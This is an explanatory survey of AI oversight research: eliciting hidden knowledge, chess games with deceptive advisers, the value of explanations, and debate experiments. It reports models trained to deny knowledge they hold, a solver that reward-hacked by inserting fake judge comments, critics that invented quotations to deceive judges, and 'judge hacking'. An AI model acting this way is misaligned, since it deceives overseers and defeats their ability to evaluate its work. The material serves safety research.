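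The theorem rules out only a guarantee, so training of this kind could still happen to produce an honest AI. It also doesn't cover methods that examine the AI's internal workings and use them to choose between systems that behave equally well. Giving the evaluator more data may not be enough. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a drone that sends its operator all the readings from its laser scanner. The drone's AI can tell from these readings what objects are nearby, but the operator can't.

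### Recovering knowledge from real models

Language models can reveal facts that they deny knowing. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three families of models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. One model, for example, gave replies that fitted a female user but denied knowing the user's gender when asked directly. An AI auditor then tried to discover each secret using a range of techniques. The most effective ones supplied the opening words of the model's reply and let the model continue. The secrets were simple facts chosen by the researchers, whereas a theft that relies on unfamiliar physics may have no such simple description for the model to reveal.

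Other methods try to get correct answers from a model without human labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) looks for a set of true-or-false labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. On a task at which models far outperform people, this gave 80% accuracy, the same as using correct labels. Five people who labelled 100 of the test examples were about 60% accurate. This is encouraging for oversight because the method got better answers from the model than the people could have given it.

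The method works only if the right concept is already prominent in the model. To show this, the researchers invented a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked the model which of two poems was better. The method failed because nothing in the model's concept of a good poem favors mentioning the sun. In the SmartVault, "the camera shows a diamond" might be more prominent in the model than "the diamond is in the room", and the two agree in every easy case.

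*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested this weakness directly. They gave a language model correct and incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems and added a character who agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random. The methods had to pick out the correct solution, but the character's opinion misled some of them. In another test, the methods had to sort political statements into true and false, but most sorted them by political leaning. The test with the character resembles the choice between the two reporters, because a method can find what somebody believes instead of what is true.

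Their second challenge was a shortage of bad examples. They trained methods to recognise malicious computer commands using data in which 50%, 99% or 100% of the commands were safe. Developers often have data like the last two, since most of what an AI agent does is harmless. The third challenge mixed mathematics with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would give confident scores to the mathematics and middle-range scores to the opinions, so an evaluator could tell which answers to rely on.

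All the existing methods did significantly worse on these tests than on standard ones. One was the SmartVault strategy of training on easy cases, which here meant using simple labelled comparisons to train a *linear probe*, a formula that calculates a true-or-false score from a model's internal activity. Combining methods helped somewhat, but not reliably. Canavan and colleagues used versions of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, and newer models may represent truth more prominently. A developer would find it hard to tell whether they do, because the researchers could measure these failures only by comparing the answers with labels that nobody would have for a truly superhuman task.

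An earlier set of tests comes closer to the SmartVault. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) has language models predict several measurements that all depend on the same underlying fact, when tampering may have falsified them. The hope was that a model would have to work out the fact to predict the measurements. The paper also checks that models can learn to predict the fact accurately from correct labels, which makes it more likely that the information is there for a detection method to find. But people know the right answers in these tests, so even a method that passed them might fail on tampering that people cannot understand.

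*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes telling a model during training how good the oversight is, from poor to strong, so that it learns how its answers should change as oversight improves. Developers would then ask it to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. The model would have to extrapolate beyond any evaluator used in training, and it could do this in two ways. It might report everything it knows, or it might answer as an extremely careful person would, like the reporter that checked for all 100 weaknesses and missed the one nobody had thought of.

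## Chess players choosing between advisers who explain their moves

Both players in a chess game see the whole board, and a beginner can learn the rules in an afternoon, but foreseeing what a move leads to is much harder. A typical position allows about 35 legal moves, so there are about 1.5 million possible sequences (35⁴) for the next two moves by each player. A weak player taking advice from a strong one is therefore much less capable than the adviser but has almost the same information.

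In *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020), Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues suggested using chess to practise dealing with an untrustworthy AI. A player would get advice from a chess AI built to help them win or from one built to make them lose, without knowing which. The deceptive AI could not recommend obvious blunders, because the player would stop listening. It would have to recommend moves that look good but turn out badly several moves later. The friendly AI would also have trouble persuading the player, because the best move can look strange to a weaker player and a deceptive AI could give the same assurances.

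### Two games with deceptive advisers

*Deception Chess*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, describes the first of two games in which a chess player had to choose between human advisers. Each player faced a computer and discussed the moves in an online chat with three stronger players, two of whom were secretly trying to make the player lose. The organiser, who writes as Zane, wanted a computer that would normally beat the player but lose to the advisers.

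| | Alex's game | Max's game |
|---|---|---|
| Player's strength | Rated roughly 800–900 | New to chess |
| Computer opponent | Komodo 12, roughly 1200–1300 | Komodo 10, officially 1400 but probably weaker |
| Honest adviser | Zane | Conor |
| Deceptive advisers | Aphyer and Adam | Blake and Henri |
| Advisers' strength | Roughly 1500–1600 | Roughly 1900 on Chess.com |
| Time limit | 3 hours (about 2.5 used) | 3 hours (just over 2 used) |
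| Result | Alex won | Max lost |

The ratings in Alex's game are Zane's estimates on the US Chess Federation's scale, and those in Max's game come from the website Chess.com, so the two columns are not directly comparable.

Alex's first big mistake was a pawn move that Adam suggested and hardly anyone opposed. Four moves later, Zane recommended an aggressive queen move. Aphyer privately thought it was the best move, and so made up a worry that the queen might get trapped and hinted that Zane was plotting against Alex. Alex played a quieter move. A chess engine later showed that the computer really could have trapped the queen, so the invented warning had saved Alex from a possibly losing blunder. The computer then gave away a pawn and made another simple mistake. Aphyer had planned to build trust and betray Alex later, but the computer lost too soon.

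Alex won without working out who was honest, though by the end he was 70% confident that it was Aphyer. He focused on judging the moves instead of the advisers, avoided risky positions, and took agreement among all three advisers as a strong sign that a move was good. He found it much easier to choose between recommended moves than to think of a good one himself. His caution also led him to reject good advice. Near the end, Zane suggested a sacrifice that would have led to a simple win, but everyone else found it suspicious.

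The decisive advice in Max's game came on move 22, when Blake urged him to capture a rook with his knight and Conor insisted that this was a horrible blunder. Max was worried about running out of time and took the rook at once, which let the computer capture his queen and checkmate him 12 moves later. Afterwards Max said he was sure that Blake had been lying. He had thought there was only one liar, but when he learned there were two, he correctly named Henri as the other with 90% confidence. Max identified the liars better than Alex did, but he still lost because he followed one of them.

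Zane never organised a third game. If both games had the same chance of a win, winning one of the two would be consistent with any chance from about 1% to 99%. The player, the computer and the advisers all changed between the games, so nobody can tell which change mattered. Even Alex's win is hard to interpret without knowing how he would have done alone. With a rating gap of 400 points, the standard formula gives the weaker player an expected score of about 9%, but the computer played worse than its estimated rating suggested.

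### Disagreements about the design

Zane thought the short time limit and Max's confusion about chess notation, which once made him move the wrong pawn, had distorted the result. A commenter replied that the experiment should measure this confusion too. People relying on AI advice about a subject they barely understand will also be confused and short of time, and preventing basic errors is part of an honest adviser's job. Another commenter thought a complete novice might lose even with three honest advisers, and compared the test to giving a hard programming task to a grandmother who had never written code. The first commenter answered that people today may understand how to control superhuman AI about as well as the grandmother understands programming. Games with three honest advisers would show how many losses come from inexperience and how many from deception.

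Another dispute was over whether a whole game makes the liars too easy to catch, since the player sees how their earlier advice turned out. Someone approving a single irreversible plan has no earlier results to judge by. Zane thought a full game was still realistic in one respect, because liars have to give mostly good advice, and a deceptive AI might likewise propose a mostly sound plan with a few fatal flaws.

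Miller and colleagues describe a game that shows when a good record is evidence of honesty. One door hides a great prize, another a small prize, and the rest hide nothing. The player opens two doors, one after the other, and before each choice an adviser who knows what is behind the doors recommends one. A deceptive adviser would never give away the great prize just to be trusted about the small one, so a player who finds the great prize can trust the next recommendation. But suppose one door hides a trap that goes off only if the player opens that door second, and the trap does far more harm than the great prize does good. A deceptive adviser would then give away the great prize to earn the player's trust. Aphyer's plan to betray Alex relied on the same idea.

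Using single positions is one way to stop players from judging advisers by their track records. In *AI debate* (2023), Richard Willis invited LessWrong readers to question two imaginary AI advisers, whose answers he wrote. One reader questioned both at length, even pretending to have rejected all their advice, and then trusted the deceptive one with 75% confidence. A chess engine scored that adviser's move at −2 for the reader, the honest adviser's move at +2, and two moves the reader had claimed to be considering instead at 0. After seeing the engine's analysis, the reader still couldn't see why the chosen move was losing. Willis pointed out that the reader had never asked the honest adviser about the flaw.

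Willis also posted a written exchange between an honest adviser and a deceptive one. Three readers, including one rated 2100, said which move they would play, and all three chose the deceptive adviser's. Willis conceded that the two moves were close in strength. One of the readers had first favoured the honest adviser but grew suspicious because its analysis was too long to check.

Critics also asked why Zane had chosen chess, which has no luck or hidden information, when real plans involve both. They suggested poker or backgammon, where they expected lying to be easier. Zane replied that the test needs three levels of player, each reliably beating the level below. According to figures cited in the discussion, a player one standard deviation better than their opponent wins about 73% of the time at chess but only 54% at backgammon, so measuring the effect of bad advice at backgammon would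 take many more games. Chess also lets advisers settle an argument by playing out the disputed moves, which people usually cannot do with a real plan. Zane wanted to forbid this, but a commenter pointed out that any detailed argument about a chess move already involves describing the moves that would follow.

### When an explanation helps

Max's advisers could discuss little with him beyond the next move or two, so they argued from general principles. Conor found it harder to justify his advice this way, because Max could not check which principles applied.

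*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person check the answer. Suppose an AI claims that a maze has a way out and draws the path. Checking whether the path crosses a wall is much quicker than solving the maze. If it crosses one, there may still be another way out, but the person knows not to rely on the AI. Now suppose an AI says that a product review is fake and highlights the words that most influenced its answer. The highlights show how the AI reached its answer, but they don't let the reader check whether the review is fake.

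Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanations allowed this kind of checking. In all five where they did, people working with the AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. Twenty-one of the other 24 showed no such gain, and in the remaining three, people did as well when they saw only the AI's answers and confidence scores. However, Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations people could check, presumably knowing how each study had turned out. The five include the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, although some of its participants had accepted false claims from the model.

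Newer experiments have found very different effects. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested people on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and showed them an AI's answers.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
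| The AI's probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| A language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

These figures imply that the AI was right on 60% of the questions, so people who read the language model's explanations did better than the AI. The explanations may have helped so much because an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, and readers can check each step of an explanation against the text. Even so, when the AI was wrong, people were also wrong more than half the time.

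*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a much smaller benefit from explanations when people took advice from an AI that combined different kinds of input. Explanations raised the share of people who followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share who overrode wrong advice fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, a change that could easily be due to chance. If everyone who did not override the wrong advice accepted it, the false approval rate rose from 60.0% to 62.3%. The ratio from the first section, acceptance of good advice divided by the false approval rate, therefore rose only from 1.17 to 1.20. There is little sign that explanations made people better at telling correct advice from wrong advice.

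Explanations can also do harm. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites an experiment in which people who read ChatGPT's explanations became less accurate when its answer was wrong. Sources may help more. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which explanations made people rely on an AI more, while sources helped them reject its wrong answers. This fits Fok and Weld's argument, because a reader can check a source.

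### Testing an explanation on moves it did not mention

Explanations of a plan usually cover what happens if everything goes as expected. In *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, Cui, Ling and Ng (2026) show why this is not enough, using the example of a plan for the second player in tic-tac-toe: win if you can, otherwise block, otherwise take the centre, then a corner, then a side. The plan draws against an opponent who starts in the centre but can lose to one who starts in a corner. The second player takes the centre, the opponent takes the opposite corner, and the plan then says to take a corner. The opponent takes the last corner, which blocks the second player and threatens to win in two places.

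Cui and colleagues had a language model turn a chess engine's analysis of a puzzle into a written plan, which a player then tried to follow. At each turn, they tested three strong replies by the opponent and continued with the one that the player handled worst. On 100 puzzles with language models as the players, the written plans improved play, though usually by less than the engine's raw analysis did. Lists of relevant concepts, such as "fork" or "king safety", usually helped little because they did not specify what to do.

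The explanation also has to be true. In *Hallucinations on the Board*, Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues (2026) split language models' chess commentary into separate claims and checked them with chess software. GPT-5.4 got 22.0% of its claims wrong without access to such software and 9.2% wrong with access. These errors are easy to miss in fluent writing. In one example, an AI judge gave 4.9 out of 5 to a commentary in which two of the three main claims contained errors.

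Hebbar and colleagues also tested whether the models' commentary identified bad moves. They used a score from 0 to 100 that is high only if a model criticises most of the bad moves and few of the good ones. Without an engine, the six models scored between 12.5 and 40.9. GPT-5.4 scored lowest, but reached 97.6 with an engine. Overall accuracy would have hidden the missed mistakes, because 224 of the 265 moves were sound.

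Even a true statement about the board can be a poor explanation. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, took 100 positions from master games and compared the best move in each with a weaker one. Stockfish, an engine far stronger than any person, played on from both moves to produce later positions. A language model saw four positions that followed the best move and four that followed the weaker one. It had to name features, written as short computer programs, that were present in the first group and absent from the second. Press and Golubev then tested each feature on 24 positions that the model had not seen:

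- Eight followed the best move and kept its advantage, so the feature should be present.
- Eight followed the weaker move, so it should be absent.
- Eight were "nearby negatives", which began with the best move but lost the advantage through a later mistake, so it should be absent here too.

A feature's score is the lowest of its accuracies on the three groups. One model's feature was that both sides had a queen and at least one rook. This matched all the examples the model had seen, but it was also true of every nearby negative, so it scored zero.

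The eight models averaged between 3.1% and 17.3% when asked directly for explanations, with Claude Fable 5 the lowest. Press and Golubev then had each model use 200,000 positions to build a collection of features that were more common in winning positions than in losing ones, and chose the most relevant features from it. This raised every model's score, and Fable 5's became the highest at 29.6%. But a feature that was present or absent at random in each position would average about 35%, because each of its three accuracies would be around 50% and the score is the lowest of the three. The models' features probably scored lower because positions from the same game look alike, so a superficial feature tends to be present in all of them or in none. The scores are still useful, since sets of features with higher scores matched Stockfish's choice of the better continuation more often.

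Fifteen titled chess players also compared pairs of explanations without knowing their scores. They preferred the higher-scoring explanation in 61% of 232 choices (95% confidence interval 50% to 72%), and two players who judged the same pair agreed only 63% of the time. Some pairs had similar scores. The preference for higher-scoring explanations was stronger when players agreed with one another. Still, these experts often could not tell from reading an explanation whether it would hold in positions they had not seen.

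## Debates before judges who lack the facts

Someone who cannot tell whether an explanation is sound could ask another adviser to look for a case where it fails. In a *debate*, two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a judge, and each can win by exposing the other's mistakes. If one debater defended the tank plan without mentioning the outflow, its opponent would gain by pointing out the omission.

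### How a debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems through a game:

1. Two AI systems, the debaters, receive the same question.
2. Each debater states its answer.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information.
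5. The winner earns a reward at the loser's expense.

Over many games, the debaters should learn to give answers they can defend against an opponent's arguments. Developers can then use the answer from the second step and skip the rest of the debate.

In the paper's example, Alice and Bob debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Each debater gives the reply it expects to be hardest to answer, so the judge can decide after a few statements without hearing every possible argument.

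The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie," because a liar has to stay consistent with everything the judge knows or could find out, and the opponent needs to find only one contradiction. Irving and colleagues tested this claim in a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, it sided with the honest one 88.9% of the time. Part of this gain came from narrowing the judge's choice to two digits. In debates where the judge could name any digit, it was right 74.4% of the time.

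A debate can also spare the judge a long calculation. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that the tank from the stock-and-flow example, which starts with 100 litres, will hold 96 litres after four minutes. The rules also require the debater to give the level after two minutes, and it says 104. Its opponent knows that the true figure is 112 and says the mistake is in the first two minutes. The dishonest debater must now give the level after one minute, and says 107, which is true. The mistake must therefore be in the second minute, when 10 litres enter and 5 leave. The judge only has to work out that 107 + 10 − 5 is 112, not 104. Each question halves the period in dispute, so ten questions are enough to narrow a process of 1,024 steps to a single step.

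This could help people like the students in those experiments, who had trouble adding up changes they could see, but not a judge who is wrong about the rule for a single step. For example, a judge who believed that the level falls whenever the inflow falls would side with the liar about the second minute. Irving and colleagues also note that the halving method works only for deterministic processes, in which the same action in the same state always has the same result. Few real plans have such predictable effects.

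They add that debaters must not be able to fake the evidence they reveal. In the digit experiment, neither debater could lie about what a pixel showed. Debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if the judge never sees the coin. Similarly, an untried plan has no result yet that either debater could show the judge.

### Consultancy and early experiments

Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one consultant argues for an answer and responds to the judge's questions. Experimenters typically assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed the consultant would be right on half the questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that people deciding whether to accept a single model's answer are in much the same position as a consultancy judge. Someone who approves an agent's plan after asking it a few questions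 is in a similar position.

Assigning consultants wrong answers may make consultancy look worse than it is, because a real adviser would usually argue for the answer it believes. Some researchers therefore use *open consultancy*, in which the consultant chooses its own answer. But an adviser trained to win approval might well argue for something false, so tests with assigned answers are also informative.

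After the digit experiment, researchers tested debate with people as both debaters and judges. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not significantly improve judges' accuracy on questions about long passages. Julian Michael and colleagues had more success in 2023 with debaters who could read a passage the judge could not see. Judges were more accurate after debates than after consultancies, where many of their errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Debate had no such advantage when GPT-4 replaced the skilled human debaters. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues got good results with AI debaters, again with a hidden passage. Judges became more accurate when the researchers selected debaters for persuasiveness.

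The benefit was much less consistent when the judge could see everything. Also in 2024, a team at Google DeepMind had weaker AI models judge debates between stronger ones on mathematics, programming and logic. Debate did better than consultancy, but it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

Debate seems to help most when the debaters have information the judge lacks, partly because they can quote facts from a passage the judge cannot see. In several experiments, the judge could trust the quotations because a computer had checked them against the text. Someone approving a plan for an unfamiliar environment also lacks information, but there may be no text to quote, and the debaters may not know what the environment will do either.

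### People judging claims about unfamiliar technology

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent study with human judges. It collected 507 judgements from people recruited online, across five experiments. The questions covered ten scientific and technological topics, such as nuclear fusion and quantum computers. In each debate, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements, one true and one false, over three turns of up to 100 words. The debaters had no text that was hidden from the judges.

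One pair of statements concerned US policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned it, which held back an existing market. The false one was that the government paid for exploratory research and then concluded that such flights weren't viable. One debater cited Concorde, which entered service in 1976, and the other replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't functionally exist.

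Carro and colleagues wanted to know whether debate corrects false beliefs or just changes people's minds regardless of the truth. They first asked each person about the general topic, for example whether humans had ever built reliable supersonic aircraft, and aimed for equal numbers of people with true and false beliefs. The two groups were usually close in size, and when they were not, a program removed random people from the larger one. Participants then chose between the two specific statements, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, read the debate and chose again. If nearly everyone had started with a false belief, even a debate that made people change their minds at random would have raised accuracy. Including both groups let the researchers count changes in each direction.

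| | Judgements | Correct before | Correct after | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57 → 73 |
| Debate | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58 → 68 |
| Debate, then a new question on the same topic | 89 people | 50.6% | 58.4% | 53 → 57 |
| Majority vote after debate | 72 groups of three | 43.1% | 62.5% | 58 → 68 |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 72 groups of three | 45.8% | 65.3% | 58 → 68 |

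Going by the percentages, 54 of the 92 people in the debate experiment were wrong at first, and 19 of them switched to the right answer. Only 4 of the 38 who were right at first switched to the wrong one. In the consultancy experiment, where people heard from a single persuasive adviser, 18 switched from the right answer to the wrong one and 16 switched the other way, but participants' confidence rose more than it did after a debate.

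The table makes debate's advantage over consultancy look clearer than it is. The debate group finished only nine points ahead, which could easily be chance. It gained more than the consultancy group partly because it started ten points behind. The improvement on new questions about the same topic was not statistically significant either.

Random guessing would be right on 50% of these questions. With 92 people, the 57.6% is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so the experiment shows that debate improved people's judgement, but not that they ended up better than chance. People who began with a true general belief were right 70% of the time after the debate, while those who began with a false one were right only 44% of the time, up from 20%. The 44% is more relevant to someone who misunderstands an environment, and most people in that group still chose the false statement after reading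 a correct argument against it.

Suppose a judge could evaluate plans with this accuracy, accepting 57.6% of those that would work and 42.4% of those that would fail. If 30% of all plans would work, as in the first section's example, about 37% of the accepted plans would work. At the weighted vote's accuracy of 65.3%, about 45% would. Both figures are better than the 30% from accepting every plan, but most of the accepted plans would still fail.

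The voting results come from a re-analysis in which Carro and colleagues put people who had read the same debate into artificial groups of three, though these people never voted together. Weighting the votes by confidence gave the right answer in 47 of the 72 groups, compared with 45 for a simple majority, so there is little evidence that weighting helped. In a separate experiment, people discussed the question in small groups after reading a debate, and their accuracy barely changed (63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after).

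Confidence was more useful for deciding which judgements to rely on. When people had read a debate about the question they were answering, they rated their confidence at 85 or more for about 28% of their judgements. Of those, 75% were right, compared with 61% overall. An organisation could act on the confident judgements and check the rest another way, but one in four of those it acted on would be wrong.

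The results were different for AI judges. When Carro and colleagues did not tell them what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading the debates, while Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of the AI judges had probably met the relevant facts in training, so their results are weak evidence of how people who lack those facts would do. There was also little evidence that adding AI judges would help. When copies of one model discussed a question, a copy in the minority often gave up the right answer to agree with the others.

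Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves, and no experts in the subjects checked them. Most of the questions were about whether something had already happened, and a person could have looked up the answers in minutes if the rules had allowed it.

### Invented worlds and a faulty fact-checker

An April 2026 experiment used AI models as judges, but put them in a position closer to that of someone facing an unknown environment. The researcher had Claude Opus 4.6 write page-long descriptions of three fictional continents, each with its own politics, history and unsolved problems. The continents were invented, so no judge could have learned about them in training. Claude also wrote 106 questions that required combining several facts, each with a correct answer and a plausible wrong one.

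One question was whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened the economy of a state called the Ossene Compact. The correct answer was that the blockade strengthened it, because losing its tin supply forced the state to develop iron smelting, and its rival lost 60% of its toll revenue. The wrong answer was that the blockade weakened it, because the state had to adopt a costly and inferior technology while its rival kept control of the mountain passes.

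Two copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B debated each question for three rounds. Both could read the description, but only one argued for the right answer. The judge was either another copy of the same model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B. The judge could not read the description, but it could submit a limited number of claims to a fact-checker, another copy of Llama 3.3 70B that could read it. The fact-checker was supposed to answer "yes" if the description supported the claim, "no" if it contradicted the claim, and "not addressed" otherwise. The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

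| Fact checks allowed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger judge | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0.0% |
| Smaller judge | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | – |

Being able to verify a few claims made both judges less accurate. The larger judge chose the dishonest side in about 6 of 318 debates with no fact checks, and in about 30 with two.

The researcher read the debates that a judge had got right without fact-checks and wrong with them, and found two main causes of these new mistakes. In one, the judge checked a true or nearly true claim by the honest debater, and the fact-checker wrongly rejected it. For example, the honest debater claimed that an organisation had paid a penalty of 200 units of iron without dispute. The description included the payment but not whether anyone had disputed it. The fact-checker should have answered "not addressed" but answered "no", and the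 judge lost trust in the honest debater. Wrong rejections like this accounted for about 60% of the larger judge's new mistakes.

The other cause was that the judge asked the fact-checker about a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater, then took the confirmation as a sign that the debater's whole argument was sound. About 80% of the smaller judge's new mistakes were of this kind. A better fact-checker would not prevent them, because the fact-checker's answers were already correct. The judge also has to know which facts would decide the question, and that is hard for someone who doesn't understand the environment.

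The perfect score with twenty checks is encouraging but rests on only 39 debates. If the real error rate were still 1.9%, as it was without checks, there would be an almost even chance of seeing no mistakes in 39 debates. A rate as high as 8% would not be very surprising either. The smaller judge could not take part because that many questions and answers exceeded its text limit.

A sample exchange in the researcher's write-up suggests why a judge who knew nothing about these worlds was right 98% of the time. The honest debater cited the iron output and the lost tolls, and the dishonest one accepted both facts but called them misleading, so a judge could compare the arguments without knowing any more. If the dishonest debater had denied the facts or invented others, the judge would have had only the two debaters' word to go on. The dishonest debaters were told to argue for the wrong answer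 but were not trained to win, and training might well teach them to invent facts.

The questions also asked what had resulted from events in the description, so both debaters could look up the answers, whereas someone proposing a blockade would have had to predict its consequences.

### When a critic helps

If a judge does not know what to check, a critic can point to a specific flaw. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested when this works, again with AI judges. One model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and defended its solution. A second copy of that model, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. Neither the solver nor the critic had to defend an answer it thought was wrong. The judge was less capable than the other two models, but it could see the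 whole problem and so had the same information they did.

Elasky and colleagues compared this with open consultancy, which had no critic. They scored the judge from 0 to 100, giving equal weight to how well it identified right solutions and wrong ones. They also read samples of the correct verdicts to see how often the judge had worked through the problem itself.

| Solver and critic | Judge | Task | Gain from the critic | Judge did its own checking: without critic → with critic |
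|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 7 to 14 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14 points | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 16 points | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | None detected | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | None detected | 67% → 53% |

The critic helped in three of the five pairings, lowering the false approval rate by 7 to 10 points while judges rejected about as many correct solutions as before. If the critic had merely made judges more suspicious, they would also have rejected more correct solutions.

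In all three successful pairings, the critic could tell right solutions from wrong ones better than the unaided judge, and the judge tested what the critic said. For example, a critic might supply an input on which the program would fail, and the judge could work out what the program did with it. In the other two pairings, the critic was about as accurate as the judge, so it had little to add. Those judges also did less checking with a critic present, and summarised its opinion instead of testing it. Because the critic's greater accuracy and the judge's testing were either both present or both absent, these five pairings cannot show how much each one matters.

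A single critique helped judges almost as much as a full debate. In the successful pairings, judges who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time as judges who also saw the rebuttals. Once the critic had pointed out a flaw and the judge had confirmed it, there was little left to argue about. Judges who saw a critique were about as accurate as the critic, so further rounds could help only by revealing something the critic had missed. On the programming problems, adding a second consultant instead of a critic did not match the effect of debate, which suggests the benefit came from the independent check rather than the extra computing.

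This result is practical because asking for one critique takes little effort. An organisation could use problems with known answers to test in advance whether its critic is more accurate than its judge and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. It would also need a judge who is able to check them. A programmer can run a program on the input a critic supplies. But if a critic says that a new drug will damage the liver, the judge may be unable to confirm it without the trial they are deciding whether to approve.

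Elasky and colleagues hope eventually to use debate for long-term planning and designing experiments. They suggest that a critic could reveal a hidden assumption about cause and effect in a scientific proposal, but they have not tested this.

### Training with debate

None of the models in these recent experiments learned from the debates. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, tested what happens when models do learn from them in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, works like RLHF but uses an AI model as the judge. The researchers trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether each answer was correct, and the solver earned a reward when the judge approved. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to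 measure progress.

In ordinary training, the judge's approval kept rising while the solver's accuracy peaked and then fell. The solver had learned to insert comments that appeared to come from the judge, and by 30% of the way through training it did so in about 90% of its answers. The judge's reasoning shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Wen and colleagues' models similarly learned to win people's approval without becoming much more accurate.

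In debate training, the same model also learned to act as a critic. If the judge's votes gave the solver a reward of r, the critic received 1 − r, so it gained whenever it persuaded the judge that an answer was wrong. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for ordinary training and 77.3% for training on the correct answers. Debate thus recovered about 45% of the gap:

(74.7 − 72.6) ÷ (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

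Kenton and colleagues think the small gain in peak accuracy matters less than accuracy staying near its peak. Developers who do not know the right answers cannot tell when accuracy starts to fall, so they may not know when to stop training.

The critic's training could also reward it for misleading the judge. In early experiments with no length limit, its critiques grew longer and it won almost every time, because the judge tended to believe longer arguments. Limiting critiques to at most 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle mistake. Telling the critic to confirm correct solutions did not help for long, because attacking them brought it more reward. Against a judge weakened by limits on its reasoning, the critic often invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply made the weakened judge more reliable, but the solver began to use capital letters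 and accusations.

Kenton and colleagues also rewarded a critic for leading the judge to the true verdict, whether the solution was right or wrong. The critic learned to do this only slowly. A critic trained to classify solutions itself could do so accurately, so convincing the judge was harder than knowing the right answer. A similar experiment by L. Wells and colleagues found that debate training made the solver more accurate but also taught the critic to deceive the judge with false criticisms.

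### Judge hacking and the low-stakes assumption

*Judge hacking* means winning a debate by exploiting a judge's errors rather than by being right. A judge that trusts long arguments is easy to exploit, and people have weaknesses too. In 2018, Irving and colleagues worried that people might refuse to give up a false belief whatever the honest debater said. Carro and colleagues cite theoretical work by Konstantinos Voudouris and others showing that a dishonest debater can win if the judge consistently errs in one direction. A panel of judges might help if its members make different errors, but people in the stock-and-flow experiments often made the same error.

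A debater may also influence a judge without saying anything false. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that debaters can choose which true facts the judge hears and how to frame them, even when the debate leads to the correct verdict. The judge might still come away with a misleading impression that affects later decisions. For example, a debate about whether a plan would meet its goal might leave a judge with the wrong idea of its side effects.

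In 2025, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, published a sketch of a *safety case* based on debate. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one concerns an AI agent that does AI research in a data centre with no outside connection. The agent works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back a research paper, after which the developers reset the data centre. The argument has four main claims:

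- Training has taught the debaters to play the debate game about as well as they can.
- When they play that well, the agent is wrong in no more than a small share of cases, ε.
- The error rate stays below ε during use, because the developers keep training the agent on debates about its work.
- An agent with that error rate cannot do unacceptable harm.

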